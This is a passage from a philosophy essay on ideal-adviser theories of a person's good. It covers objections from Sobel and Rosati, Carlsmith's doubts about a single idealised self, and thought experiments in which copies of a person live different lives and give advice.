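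The informed Lonnie isn't thirsty and may not want a drink himself. Railton asks what the informed Lonnie would want for the Lonnie who is ill. Michael Smith used the same distinction in the 1990s in a theory about what people have reason to do. In one of his cases, a man has lost at squash and is so angry that he might hit his opponent. A perfectly calm version of him would cross the court and shake hands, but would advise the angry man to leave at once.

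On these theories, an ideal adviser can't be wrong about what is good for Righty, because her wishes determine it. A Lefty with ten more years of experience might seem closer to this ideal, because she began as Righty and now knows more, but as a real adviser she can still be wrong.

In the mid-1990s David Sobel, Don Loeb and Connie Rosati attacked this idea. One objection is that anyone who knew that much would be too different to speak for the person she advises. Sobel suggested that the informed self might see an ordinary life as we see life after severe brain damage, and think her actual self would be better off dead. Rosati argued that so much information could change someone's personality, and that a person may have no reason to care what someone so changed wants for her.

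A further objection is that no single mind could compare all the lives a person might lead. The adviser would apparently have to live each life to know what it is like from the inside, and earlier lives would interfere with later ones. Someone who has lived in a big city can't then find out what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community and know of nothing else. Erasing the adviser's memory between lives would solve that problem, but she would have to remember them all at the end to compare them, and the order in which the memories came back might affect which life she preferred.

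Defenders can reply to the first objection that the adviser should want what is best for the actual person. This rules out contempt but is nearly circular, because the theory was supposed to explain what "best for her" means. They can reply to the second that Righty needs only someone who knows enough about the museum and the auction house, not someone who has lived every possible life. This works well for everyday choices but gives up the claim that full information defines a person's good. Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders have overlooked the different roles idealisation can play. He still wants to idealise a person's attitudes, but not in the usual way.

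Copies would help with only part of the second objection. Each of a hundred copies could lead a different life and report on it, so nobody's memory would have to be erased. But someone would still have to compare the reports, and each copy's standards might have changed over the life she led.

### Idealised selves that disagree

In 2021, Joe Carlsmith doubted that there is a single ideal version of a person to consult. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its favourite world, which is full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in patterns. The world's value depends on concepts no human could understand. Carlsmith can create either that world or one full of happy puppies, and the giant mind tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or has lost touch with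 everything he cares about.

A person could grow into many different giant minds, and what she ends up valuing may depend on which books she reads first or whom she meets. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether a better-informed version of herself would have read the book. If she read it, she would then say yes, because the book had made her an egoist.

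Letting the person choose the process that idealises her doesn't help much, because her present preferences about it may conflict or be mistaken. If she asks which process her idealised self would choose, she has to know which idealised self to ask, and almost any process could produce someone who approved of it. Her present preferences can still offer some guidance, as Pettigrew's example of Giang shows. Giang is very serious and wishes he valued frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. If a copy of Giang spent a year with Gail and became more playful, Giang would have good reason to take the copy's advice about how to spend an evening. He wouldn't have the same reason to listen to a copy who had come to despise serious people.

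Carlsmith hopes that his idealised selves would agree about some things. Hardly any of them would want him to spend his life eating bricks, so he can be confident that this would be a mistake. Where they disagree, he thinks no fact about them settles what he should value. He can treat them as possible advisers, but he has to choose which to trust, and by choosing he partly decides what sort of person to be.

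Suppose ten copies of Pre spend five years reading, travelling and arguing, each in a different order, and then all write to Righty. All ten tell her to make peace with her sister. Five tell her to finish the biography, and the other five tell her to give it up and teach. If Righty understands how they spent those years and would have been willing to do the same, she has a good reason to make peace with her sister. She could still ask the copies what they learned about teaching, but she would have to decide for herself whether to finish the biography.
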